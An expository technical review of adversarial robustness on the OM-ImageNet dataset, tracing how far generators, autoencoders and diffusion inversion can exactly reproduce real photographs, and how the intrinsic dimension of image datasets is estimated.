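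Some indirect evidence suggests that most labels were still correct after the attack. On-manifold training with a single generator had slightly lowered accuracy in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, but on OM-ImageNet it raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.4 to 6.1 percentage points over normal training. This gain would be surprising if a large share of the attacked pictures belonged to another class. It is weaker evidence that the pictures were realistic, because pictures with odd textures and correct labels could still improve training.

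### Attacks the classifiers never trained against

Lin and colleagues also tested their classifiers on several attacks that none of the training methods had used. Most of these search for the most damaging version of a distortion: fog, snow, elastic warping, wavy Gabor patterns, or changes to the image's JPEG-compressed data. Two others change pixels directly but limit the length of the change (L2) or the sum of its absolute values (L1).

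The table gives accuracies in percent for the projected test images and for the original photographs they were made from. All the classifiers were trained on projected images.

| Attack | Standard adversarial, projected | Dual manifold, projected | Standard adversarial, photographs | Dual manifold, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.31 | 77.96 | 71.08 | 74.72 |
| Pixel-space | 38.88 | 37.86 | 37.32 | 34.63 |
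| Fog | 19.76 | 31.78 | 23.28 | 36.25 |
| Snow | 46.39 | 51.19 | 45.88 | 50.56 |
| Elastic | 50.32 | 56.09 | 46.72 | 54.14 |
| Gabor | 50.43 | 51.61 | 46.17 | 45.39 |
| JPEG | 10.23 | 14.31 | 9.00 | 13.29 |
| L2 | 41.98 | 51.36 | 39.72 | 48.42 |

On projected images, dual training did better against every unfamiliar attack, including L1 (29.68% versus 21.21%). A reviewer asked whether the improvement came from the manifold or just from training on a wider variety of attacks, and suggested comparing dual training with standard adversarial training that also included rotations or other kinds of pixel change. The published tables don't include this comparison.

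In the supplement, Lin and colleagues repeated dual training with smaller code limits and the same pixel limit. When they reduced the code limit η from 0.02 to 0.005, accuracy fell from 31.78% to 22.40% under fog and from 51.36% to 43.85% under L2. The lower figures are close to those of standard adversarial training, so larger changes to the code seem responsible for the gains under fog and L2. Accuracy under the Gabor and JPEG attacks hardly depended on η but depended strongly on the pixel limit ε. When ε fell from 4/255 to 1/255, accuracy dropped from 51.61% to 24.35% under Gabor and from 14.31% to 2.71% under JPEG.

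By contrast, accuracy on unaltered images was still 76.24% at η = 0.005, so most of the gain over standard adversarial training's 73.31% remained. As η approaches zero, the on-manifold term becomes the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which standard adversarial training never uses. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the classifier on unaltered images again.

Later results on the same dataset support this. Lau and colleagues tested interpolated adversarial training, which blends pairs of pictures, trains on both clean and attacked ones, and needs no generator. Its accuracy was 76.75% without an attack and 27.07% under fog, so it achieved most of the improvement in both. Its accuracy was only 43.24% under the L2 attack and 9.41% under the on-manifold attack, so robustness to these two attacks does seem to require changes to the latent code.

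The supplement also reports that a larger η improved both accuracy on unaltered images and robustness to unfamiliar attacks. The reviewer who had asked about the generator's faults pointed out that increasing η can't keep helping indefinitely. The largest value tested was the default, 0.02, so the experiment doesn't show where the benefit ends.

### How stable are the figures?

Another reviewer asked how much the results would vary between runs, and the paper gives no error bars. Two papers trained TRADES on the same dataset, so comparing their results gives a rough check. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes any difference between the classifier's outputs for a clean picture and its attacked version.

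Both groups trained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs with a penalty weight of 6. Lin and colleagues obtained 69.88% accuracy without an attack and 46.06% under the pixel-space attack, while Lau and colleagues obtained 72.34% and 47.76%. Under fog, accuracy was 18.14% for Lin and colleagues and 26.86% for Lau and colleagues.

The 8.7-point difference under fog is large compared with dual training's 12-point advantage. It may come from chance or from an unreported change in the setup. Either way, the fog result is less certain than reporting it to two decimal places suggests. The L2 result looks more certain, since the two versions of TRADES differed by only 0.4 points on that attack and dual training gained more than nine points.

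Adding on-manifold examples helped TRADES less uniformly than it helped standard adversarial training. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose by 12.5 points under fog, 9.6 under JPEG and 8.7 under L2. It fell by about one point each under snow and Gabor, and by 3.5 points under the pixel-space attack.

### Returning to photographs

The original photographs have no codes, so they can't be starting points for the same on-manifold attack, but they can be used to test whether the results carry over. The normally trained classifier's accuracy fell from 74.72% on projected images to 67.21% on photographs, so it had evidently learned something specific to the generator's pictures. Accuracy fell much less for classifiers trained with one-step on-manifold attacks, from 80.77% to 79.15%. Varying the codes may have made these classifiers rely less on details specific to the generator.

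Dual training still did better than standard adversarial training on unaltered photographs and against five unfamiliar attacks, but no longer against Gabor. Its disadvantage under the pixel-space attack grew from 1.0 to 2.7 points. The L1 results for photographs are unusable, because the figures for all four defended classifiers repeat those for projected images to two decimals, presumably through a copying error. Oddly, all four classifiers withstood Fog better on photographs than on projected images, although without an attack they were less accurate on photographs.

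A reviewer questioned the idea behind this test, arguing that training and test photographs come from the same dataset, so the test photographs should also lie on the manifold if StyleGAN had captured it. Lin and colleagues replied that the projected images only approximate the photographs, and that exactness refers to the images on which the classifier trains. This resolves the apparent contradiction by giving up any claim about photographs. The reviewer also asked them to measure the mismatch and relate it to the loss of accuracy, and still considered the paper unready for publication after the reply.

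It is also unclear who would use the method. Someone who has the photographs can train on them directly, so another reviewer argued that the fair comparison is between dual training on projected images and standard adversarial training on the photographs. Lin and colleagues' tables don't include that comparison, because they trained all their classifiers on projected images.

Lau and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, using a GAN to find codes and testing on the real photographs. Without an attack, dual training reached 82.77% accuracy, compared with 84.15% for standard adversarial training, a small loss where OM-ImageNet had shown an improvement. Under a 20-step pixel-space attack, it reached 45.01%, compared with 49.85%. It was still much better against unfamiliar attacks, reaching 56.72% rather than 45.16% under elastic warping and 28.60% rather than 18.75% under L2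 attacks.

Lau and colleagues think the GAN's inexact reconstructions lowered pixel-space robustness but, to their surprise, also improved the results against unfamiliar attacks. If they are right, those gains don't require exact manifold information, so the similar gains on OM-ImageNet aren't evidence that such information helps.

The CIFAR-10 results also raise doubts about the pixel-space figures on OM-ImageNet. The accuracy of dual training was 45.01% under a simpler gradient attack but 34.08% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. This drop was more than twice that for standard adversarial training, so the gradient attack had overestimated the robustness of dual training in particular. Neither paper reports AutoAttack results for OM-ImageNet, so the 37.86% figure there could be too high for the same reason.

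In their reply to the reviewers, Lin and colleagues suggested projecting each incoming photograph onto the manifold before classifying it. This raised accuracy on photographs under the pixel-space attack from 34.63% to 64.39%. Three reviewers dismissed the result because the attacker in this test didn't know about the projection. A realistic attacker would design the change to survive projection.

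The conference accepted Lin and colleagues' paper despite these doubts. The area chair wrote in the published decision, "I don't believe the claim that this defense works", but found the dataset an interesting idea and hoped for further studies with it.

### Did the generator see the test photographs?

Lin and colleagues give conflicting accounts of StyleGAN's training data. In the main paper, they describe a generator that models the new training split of 69,480 photographs. In the supplement, they state that they used Mixed-10's training set of 77,237. The new test split has 7,200 photographs and Mixed-10's own test set has only 3,000, so at least 4,200 (58%) of the new test photographs must come from Mixed-10's training set. If the split was random, the number is about 6,900.

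If the supplement is right, StyleGAN was trained on most of the photographs later used for testing. StyleGAN trains without labels, so this wouldn't leak the test labels. The overlap could make projections of the test photographs more faithful than projections of new photographs. It would also give on-manifold and dual training indirect information about the test photographs that adversarial training on pixels alone doesn't have.

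The effect is probably small, because each photograph was one of about 77,000 in the generator's training set, and W+ is flexible enough to fit pictures outside that set. Retraining StyleGAN on the 69,480 training photographs alone would show whether the accuracy gains depend on the overlap.

### Later work on the dataset

The main later use of OM-ImageNet is by some of the same researchers. Lau and colleagues tested a method that changes both the code and the pixels of the same picture, whereas dual training makes two separate attacked versions. Their method also blends pairs of training pictures. On OM-ImageNet, its accuracy was 50.85% under the pixel-space attack and 23.92% under the on-manifold attack, both higher than with dual training. It also did better against all six unfamiliar attacks they tested, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.96% to 73.72%.

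Much of the improvement in pixel-space robustness doesn't require a generator. In the same comparison, TRADES reached 47.76%, and MART, which treats misclassified training examples differently from correctly classified ones, reached 45.43%. Neither used manifold information. Their accuracy fell to 10.04% and 8.61% under the on-manifold attack, so only training on changed codes helped much against it.

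*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) used the setup of dual manifold training, with a StyleGAN trained on ImageNet. On-manifold training again failed against pixel-space attacks, leaving 0.03% accuracy, and standard adversarial training failed against on-manifold attacks. Lin and colleagues reported the same 0.03% for their one-step version, so the figure may not be an independent result. The 2022 paper also found both failures on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, where the generator only approximates the data. The failures therefore don't seem to depend on an exact manifold.

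## Whether generators can reproduce real photographs

The most direct test of the exact manifold assumption on photographs is inversion, which means searching for a code that makes the generator reproduce a photograph that was not in its training data. If the assumption holds, a perfect search would reduce the reconstruction error to zero for every photograph, or to the level of the camera's noise if M contains only noise-free pictures.

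### Finding a code

One way to find a photograph's code is to train an encoder, which returns a code in a single pass. The other is optimisation, the kind of gradient search Lin and colleagues used to project their photographs. Optimisation is slow, typically taking hundreds or thousands of steps and several restarts, according to *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019). Abdal, Qin and Wonka chose it anyway in *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) because encoders usually have trouble with images unlike the ones they were trained on.

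Neither method can prove that an image has no code. A small error shows that a good code exists, but a large error may only mean that the search missed one. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, tested inversion on pictures generated by the original StyleGAN, so each had a matching code. The search often found a reasonably close picture, but with differences, particularly in the background. The paper concluded that the mapping from codes to images was too complicated for the search to succeed reliably.

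### Measuring the error

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. It depends on the scale, so the same error is four times as large when pixel values run from −1 to 1 as when they run from 0 to 1. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) removes this dependence and puts the result on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

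where R is the width of the range of pixel values. Higher is better. An extra 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error, and an extra 6 means about half the typical error per pixel value.

LPIPS, the perceptual measure that Lin and colleagues used to build their dataset, is not very sensitive to small shifts in texture that people don't notice. That makes it useful for judging picture quality, but the exact manifold assumption requires G(z) = x in every pixel. Pixel-space attacks are also limited in pixel values, so MSE and PSNR are better measures for testing the assumption.

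### How far GANs were from photographs

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, studied how to recover an image from few measurements by searching a generator's codes. They distinguished three sources of error: the image may be far from the generator's range (representation error), the measurements may contain too little information, or the search may fail to find the best code.

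To separate the sources of error, they first generated images from random codes and tried to recover those images. The search succeeded almost perfectly, so it worked well when a code existed. They then ran the search on complete test images that the generators hadn't seen in training, which also removed the measurement error. With a VAE that used 20 numbers per code, the average squared error on handwritten digits was 0.005 per pixel. With a DCGAN that used 100 numbers per code, it was 0.020 per pixel on photographs of faces, whose pixel values ran from −1 to 1.

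On a scale from 0 to 1, the second figure is also 0.005, or a PSNR of 23 dB. The typical error per value is about 18 of 255 brightness steps. For a 64 by 64 colour picture, the projected image is therefore about 7.8 away from the photograph, while the largest perturbation allowed by ε = 4/255 has a length of 1.74.

Bora and colleagues attribute most of this error to the generator, assuming that the search works as well on photographs as on generated images. That is plausible but not certain, because the generated images came from typical codes, and a photograph's best code might be in an unusual region that is harder to search. Bora and colleagues also penalised codes far from zero, which can pull the search away from the closest match. The true representation error could therefore be somewhat lower than measured.

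The StyleGAN2 paper made a similar comparison with a much better generator. For each picture of a car or face, a search looked in W, the space of single 512-number style codes, for the code that best reproduced the picture, and the error was measured with LPIPS. The search reproduced StyleGAN2's own pictures almost perfectly, but its versions of real photographs clearly differed from the originals, even though the photographs came from the training set. Since the search worked on generated pictures, the photographs most likely had no matching code in W.

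That search failed to match the photographs even though it could adjust more than 512 numbers. StyleGAN2 also receives random noise at each layer to create fine detail such as hair, and the researchers optimised this noise too, with a penalty to stop it from storing recognisable parts of the picture. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the noise consists of about 2.8 million numbers, nearly as many as the 3.1 million pixel values.

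### Cats in a face generator

Giving the search more numbers to adjust can reduce the error. Abdal and colleagues used a StyleGAN trained only on faces. They got no reasonable results in W, so they moved to the extended space W+, which has a separate style code for each of the generator's 18 layers and so increases the total from 512 numbers to 9,216. In W+ they got a very good likeness of Barack Obama, though it was slightly smoothed and missing some minor detail.

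The search also found recognisable versions of cats, dogs, cars and paintings using a generator made for faces. The test set held 25 images across these four kinds and faces. The average remaining loss, on the paper's scale, was 0.31 for faces, 0.74 for cats, 0.85 for dogs, 1.27 for cars and 3.45 for paintings, taking the better of two starting points for each.

Despite those averages, a cut-off on the loss could not reliably separate faces from everything else. When the researchers shifted a face 140 pixels to the right, its loss was 0.78, slightly worse than the average cat. The generator had learned from carefully aligned faces, so it fitted a badly centred face poorly even though the photograph was real. The search could also reproduce a face with the nose removed, without restoring the nose.

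Abdal and colleagues suspect that the generator's early layers still produce something like a face, and that the later layers cover it up. When they blended the codes of two non-face images from different classes, outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an on-manifold attack will find sensible images nearby.

The codes separated the images better than the loss did. The codes for faces were at an average distance of 31 from the generator's average code, and those for shifted, resized and rotated faces were at distances between 38 and 49. Cats were at 71 and paintings at more than 100. A limit of 60, for example, would have kept the faces and excluded the cats in this small sample. But the manifold would then depend on the limit somebody chose as well as on the generator's range.

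So a generator with a short code misses real photographs, and with a long code it can produce pictures that it should exclude. The StyleGAN2 researchers avoided W+ for the second reason, since it can fit "arbitrary images that should have no latent representation". *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (2021) removes the first layers of a trained generator and searches over the inputs to the remaining ones, which have more degrees of freedom. This greatly reduced the representation error, which is useful for recovering damaged photographs. But it doesn't help the exact manifold assumption, because the remaining layers can also produce pictures that should be excluded.

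### Autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

GANs are no longer the best way to reproduce a given photograph. Most current image generators are latent diffusion or flow models, which rely on an autoencoder. Developers test the autoencoder by encoding and decoding photographs, usually from ImageNet's validation set, as in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) used 4,096 randomly chosen ImageNet evaluation images.

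*Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares about 20 autoencoders on 256×256-pixel ImageNet photographs and on about 3,000 crops from documents such as newspapers and exam papers. The distance in the table below is calculated from the PSNR for photographs, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Autoencoder | Numbers in the code | Share of pixel values | PSNR, photographs | Distance | PSNR, documents |
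|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-AE (Sana) | 2,048 | 1.0% | 24.82 | 25.5 | 15.62 |
| Cosmos CI16x16 | 4,096 | 2.1% | 25.13 | 24.6 | 15.55 |
| Qwen 2.0, f32c128 | 8,192 | 4.2% | 29.69 | 14.5 | 22.13 |
| Qwen 2.0, f16c64 | 16,384 | 8.3% | 32.72 | 10.3 | 26.00 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 16,384 | 8.3% | 32.84 | 10.1 | 26.24 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 32,768 | 16.7% | 34.34 | 8.5 | 27.72 |
| Qwen 2.0, f16c128 | 32,768 | 16.7% | 35.90 | 7.1 | 30.45 |
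| RAE (DINOv2) | 196,608 | 100% | 19.24 | 48.4 | 14.32 |

The figures seem reliable, at least for the older models. *LoopVAE* (2026) reports 32.80 for the FLUX autoencoder, almost the same as the 32.84 here. The test photographs may not have been new to every model, since the Qwen autoencoders trained on billions of images, which could include copies of some ImageNet photographs. But their decoders have only about 250 million parameters, so they can't have memorised more than a tiny share of the training images.

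Apart from the last row, longer codes go with smaller errors, and the Qwen researchers treat the number of values in the code as the main limit on fidelity. In their own models, the squared error roughly halves each time the code doubles, from 8,192 numbers to 16,384 and then to 32,768. If photographs formed a sheet with fewer than 8,192 dimensions and the networks had learned to follow it, the error should already have levelled off near the noise, but it hasn't. However, these networks use convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, so they may be poor at exploiting the structure of a whole scene. The trend therefore can't rule out such a sheet that a different network would find.

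RAE is the exception. Its code has as many numbers as the picture has pixel values, enough in principle to store the picture exactly, yet it has the worst PSNR in the table. This is because its encoder builds on DINOv2, which was trained to extract features for recognition rather than to reproduce pixels. Code length limits what a generator can reproduce, but an encoder can discard much of the detail even when the code is long enough to store it.

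Documents are also real images, and their copies are worse in every row. The comparison measures legibility by running text recognition on the original and the copy. Agreement is 96% for the best Qwen model, 15% for Cosmos CI16x16, 7% for DC-AE and 4% for RAE. Small text errors barely lower PSNR. Changing "orange" to "orango" lowers it by less than half a decibel, but changes the true label for a classifier that reads words.

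### From decibels to distance

A PSNR of 35.90 sounds precise, but it is easier to judge as a distance in pixel space. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it corresponds to

$$\mathrm{MSE}=10^{-35.90/10}\approx0.000257.$$

A 256 by 256 colour picture has 196,608 values, so the distance between the photograph and its copy is

$$\sqrt{196{,}608\times0.000257}\approx7.11.$$

The most accurate autoencoder in the comparison therefore moves a typical photograph slightly further than a pixel-space attack with ε = 4/255 may, since the limit for that attack is 6.96. For FLUX.1 the distance is 10.1, about one and a half times the attacker's limit. Both lengths grow with the square root of the number of pixel values, so the break-even point is always a PSNR of

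$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{4}\approx36.1.$$

If a PSNR figure is an average over images, this conversion gives the geometric mean of their distances, and the ordinary mean is larger.

A reconstruction error and an adversarial perturbation of the same size can affect a classifier differently. An attacker chooses the direction that most affects the classifier, and reconstruction errors usually don't point that way. They are also concentrated around edges and fine texture, where a single value can be off by much more than four steps. But Fawzi and colleagues' guarantee for the closest-output defence subtracts the full distance between the photograph and the generator's range. If that distance were 7.1, the defence would have no guaranteed robustness unless in-distribution robustness exceeded 14.2.

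The true distance to the range should be smaller, because an encoder doesn't search for the closest output. A search starting from the encoder's code could find a closer output, though the published comparison doesn't show how much closer.

Weak camera noise would explain little of the gap. Independent noise of one brightness step has a length of 1.74, equivalent to a PSNR of 48.1, and contributes at most about 6% of the best model's squared error. Many photographs are noisier than that, and ImageNet's also carry traces of JPEG compression. Shrinking a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels averages out some of both. Without measuring the noise in each test photograph, nobody can tell how much of the best model's error of 7.1 is detail that a generator should reproduce.

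### Inverting diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models can start from a photograph and run their generating process backwards to find the noise that would produce it. In a flow model, a network gives a velocity u for each picture x and time t. The simplest generating step, called an Euler step, is

$$x_{j-1}=x_j-h\,u(x_j,t_j).$$

To undo it, one needs the velocity at x_j, but x_j is exactly what the inversion is looking for. The usual shortcut uses the velocity at the known point instead:

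$$\hat{x}_j=x_{j-1}+h\,u(x_{j-1},t_{j-1}).$$

*Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) points out that this inversion is exact only in special cases, such as when the velocity stays constant from one step to the next. Suppose the picture is a single number and the velocity is u(x, t) = x. A step of h = 0.1 multiplies the number by 0.9, and the approximate inverse multiplies the result by 1.1, which leaves 99% of the original. After ten such steps there and back, 90.4% remains. A hundred steps of 0.01 cover the same total time and leave 99.0%. This loss is numerical integration error, and it would occur even if the network were perfect.

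DDIM, the standard deterministic sampler for diffusion models, has the same problem. *Rex* (2025) tests DDIM on 100 real images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compares it with a reversible solver, whose steps can be undone exactly. Errors measured in the autoencoder's latent code come only from integration and rounding, while pixel errors also include the autoencoder's own error.

| Method and arithmetic | Error in the code, 10 steps | Error in the code, 50 steps | Error in pixels, 50 steps |
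|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 32-bit | 0.357 | 0.0166 | 0.00336 |
| Rex (Euler), 32-bit | 0.0000000038 | 0.0000000009 | 0.00186 |
| Rex (Euler), 16-bit | 0.0000016 | 0.0000125 | 0.00187 |

All entries are mean squared errors. With 32-bit arithmetic, all four reversible methods tested had a pixel error of 0.00186 at every number of steps, so this error comes from the autoencoder. DDIM's pixel error was 15 times as large at 10 steps and 1.8 times as large at 50.

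The third source of error is limited precision. A computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.456 to 123 and gets 123, and subtraction can't recover the lost digits. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes the binary version of this problem and uses 64-bit numbers for the sensitive additions. In the Rex test, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic made the error in the code about 14,000 times as large at 50 steps but raised the pixel error by less than 1%.

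*Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (2025) also found that the autoencoder was the main source of error, here on scientific images of fluids and calcium activity. With the paper's models, even DDIM came close to the autoencoder's own reconstruction.

Newer flow models don't always invert images better than older diffusion models. *Delta Rectified Flow Sampling for Text-to-Image Editing* (2025) found a much larger reconstruction error at every step for Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model, than for Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) found that errors from Euler steps build up most when few steps are used. Solving each backward step by repeated correction is of limited help, since the error fluctuated as the number of corrections grew in the experiments of *SteerFlow* (2026).

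### Why perfect inversion proves little

Reversible solvers work by carrying two pictures, x and y, and updating each with the help of the other. In simplified form, a step is

$$x'=x+F(y),\qquad y'=y+F(x'),$$

and subtracting in the opposite order undoes it:

$$y=y'-F(x'),\qquad x=x'-F(y).$$

This works for any function F. The reconstruction would be perfect apart from rounding even if the network were untrained and the picture were random noise. An exact reconstruction needs both final vectors, so the full code is twice as long as the input picture or compressed code.

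Near-perfect inversion is therefore not evidence for or against photographs forming a thin set. A model whose noise has as many entries as its input can assign a noise code to every input, as the identity map does. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the autoencoder does all the compression, reducing a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a code of 16,384 numbers, or 2.1% of its pixel values. The diffusion part can be inverted from any such code, realistic or not, so only the autoencoder's error helps determine whether a photograph is in the system's range.

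An exact code may also be of little use for changing the picture. In the editing test in *Rex*, a reversible method called EDICT returned images that looked the same as the originals, whatever the requested edit. In *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing*, Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi (2026) requested changes that had little to do with the original photograph, and most exactly reversible solvers produced much worse pictures than nearly reversible ones. They attribute this to numerical instability, where small deviations from the original path grow as the process runs. These tests changed the text prompt rather than the code, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on codes.

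### What would settle the question

A decisive test would use photographs taken after the generator's training ended, so that none could be in the training set. Researchers would report the code's full length, including any noise inputs and second vectors. They would also run the same search on the generator's own outputs, as Bora and colleagues and the StyleGAN2 researchers did, to show that the search can find a code when one exists.

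The noise has to be measured separately, which could be done by photographing a still scene many times with a fixed camera and averaging the pictures to estimate the scene without noise. If the projected image of a single exposure were as close to that average as the remaining noise allowed, the generator would have reproduced everything it could reasonably be expected to. Repeating this with codes of several lengths would show whether the error levels off at some length well below the number of pixel values.

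The generator would also have to fail to reproduce pictures outside M. The Qwen comparison covers photographs, faces and documents, but doesn't test this. Static is too easy a test, because almost any compressed code fails to reproduce it. Better tests are faces without noses, photographs with a patch from another scene, and adversarial examples made by pixel-space attacks.

Adversarial examples are the hardest of these to reject with current autoencoders. On unaltered images, the best Qwen model's typical error per value is about 1.8 brightness steps for high-resolution faces and 7.7 for documents. An attack with ε = 4/255 changes each value by at most four steps, so a single cut-off on reconstruction error that accepted the documents would also accept most attacked faces.

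## Measurements of the dimension and shape of image data

Reconstruction error depends on the generator and the search as well as on the photographs, but researchers can also estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of images from the distances between them, without using a generator. This estimate sets the minimum number of values in the input code of any generator whose output changes at a bounded rate with its input.

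### Dimension from the distances between neighbours

If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them brings in four times as many neighbours. In a set with d dimensions, the number grows by a factor of 2^d. Let T_j(x) be the distance from an image x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Of the neighbours closer than the k-th, a share u^d should on average lie within u times the k-th distance, and it follows that the logarithm of T_k/T_j averages 1/d. The maximum-likelihood estimate inverts this average:

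$$\hat d_k(x)=\frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\ln\big(T_k(x)/T_j(x)\big)}.$$

Suppose an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 5, 7, 9 and 10. The logarithms of 10/5, 10/7 and 10/9 are 0.693, 0.357 and 0.105. Their average is 0.385, and the estimated dimension is its reciprocal, 2.6. Nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. If the distances are 9, 9.5, 9.8 and 10, the average is 0.059 and the estimate is 17.

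The method assumes that the density of images is roughly constant within each neighbourhood, so it works best when neighbours are close, which they rarely are in high dimensions. Halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour in a d-dimensional set takes 2^d times as many images, or about 8.8 trillion times as many when d is 43.

### Estimates for well-known datasets

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this estimator to seven image collections. For each of several values of k, they averaged the inverses of the estimates for many images, then inverted the average.

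| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13 | 21 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 |

An estimate of 43 dimensions for ImageNet is far below the 150,528 pixel values in each image. If this estimate were correct, the 2d + 1 rule implies that 87 numbers would be enough to give every photograph its own code, varying continuously with the image. Yet autoencoders with thousands of code entries still reconstruct images with visible errors. Either these networks are far from finding the best code, or the estimate misses most of the dimensions.

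Pope and colleagues checked the estimator on images from BigGAN, whose code has 128 entries. They set all but a few entries to zero, so the dimension of the outputs could not exceed the number of free entries. With ten free entries, the estimates settled around 10 for pictures of basenji dogs and stayed lower for pictures of coffee. They then varied the number of free entries, using 10,000 basenji pictures each time.

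| Free code entries | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, k = 3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Estimate, k = 20 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The estimates follow the number of free entries fairly well up to 16 and then level off. BigGAN may hardly use the additional entries for this breed, or 10,000 pictures may be too few to reveal them. ImageNet has over a hundred times as many pictures, which should help, but the check doesn't validate an estimate as high as 43.

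Another of their experiments shows how large the error can be. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 in up to 2,560 independent directions, so the data had at least that many dimensions, but the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197. They say this is probably because there were too few images. The noise was strong, with a standard deviation of about 74 brightness steps, assuming pixel values were scaled to run from 0 to 1. Camera noise of one step would also add dimensions, but it would barely change the distances between different photographs, so the estimate would stay almost the same.

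The estimator can also overestimate dimension. Pope and colleagues applied it to the letters of FONTS without shifts or rotations and got estimates of 1.8 to 3.2. That collection is a finite set of separate images, so its strict dimension is zero.

Other estimators gave different results. Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 as 96 with GeoMLE, which is designed to correct for curvature and uneven density; 11 with TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours; and 7 with a method based on paths between neighbours. They preferred maximum likelihood because the other three failed the ten-entry basenji check. But GeoMLE recovered the dimension of high-dimensional cubes well, so its higher estimate for CIFAR-10 deserves some weight.

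### The 2026 criticism

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested the maximum likelihood and TwoNN estimators on artificial manifolds of known dimension. They found that both fall further below the true dimension as it rises. This result also applies to pixels, because the formula uses only distances, and it agrees with the noise experiment on CIFAR-10. A low estimate for photographs therefore can't rule out a high dimension.

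Their main theorem shows that the true dimension of a neural network's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, can't rise from one layer to the next. This is because nearly all common layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and a function that does so can't increase dimension. Yet published estimates usually rise through the early layers, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms. In language models, they attribute the rise to a point's near and far neighbours moving away from it by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios in the formula towards one.

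That explanation does not apply to pixels, which pass through no layers before researchers measure them. But the theorem does apply to them, because they are the input to the first layer. If the estimate at a later layer is higher than the pixel estimate and is a true lower bound, then the pixel data must have at least that many dimensions, so the pixel estimate was too low.

The paper also proves that the word representations in a language model have dimension zero, because a finite vocabulary gives only finitely many points. Schulte and Rügamer restrict this result to models that read tokens. But stored image files are also finite in number, so dimension estimates for photographs and the exact manifold assumption itself must refer to images before their pixel values are rounded.

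### Dimension from a diffusion model

A diffusion model can be used to estimate dimension without comparing neighbouring images. It is trained on images with Gaussian noise of many strengths σ and learns how the density of noisy images changes from point to point. If the original images form a d-dimensional sheet in a D-dimensional space, the noise spreads their probability into the other D − d directions. As σ grows, the density at a point on the sheet falls in proportion to σ^−(D−d). For a line in a plane, for example, doubling σ halves the density. The slope of the log density against log σ is therefore −(D − d), and adding D gives d, the dimension around that image. The slope can be computed from the network's output alone.

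A related method adds weak noise to the same image many times and collects the network's corrections. Close to the manifold, the corrections point straight back to it, so they span D − d independent directions. Both methods depend on the network being accurate at low noise levels, where the corrections become very large.

They also require a choice of σ, and for photographs this choice can determine the answer. Suppose noise-free images form a flat d-dimensional sheet and the camera adds independent noise of strength s. At a noise-free picture, the slope method then gives

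$$\hat d(\sigma)=d+(D-d)\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With d = 43, D = 150,528 and camera noise of one brightness step, the estimated dimension is about 75,300 at σ = 1 step, 1,530 at 10 steps and 58 at 100 steps. A real image manifold would hardly be flat over such a distance. So the dimension estimated for photographs would depend on σ even with a perfect diffusion model. Nearest-neighbour estimates have no explicit σ, but the distances between photographs set a similarly coarse scale. Photographs can have a low estimated dimension at that scale and still contain fine detail that needs thousands of code entries.

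### Separate pieces with different dimensions

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) tested whether images form several disconnected pieces. If they do, no single continuous generator with Gaussian codes can match them exactly, as in the example of the two arcs.

They used the classes as stand-ins for the pieces and trained Wasserstein autoencoders, whose decoders serve as generators. They compared a single model trained on all images with a separate model for each class, using the same total computation. As a control, they also assigned images to the separate models at random. The table gives FID scores, which compare the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better.

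| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
| One per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |
| One per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |

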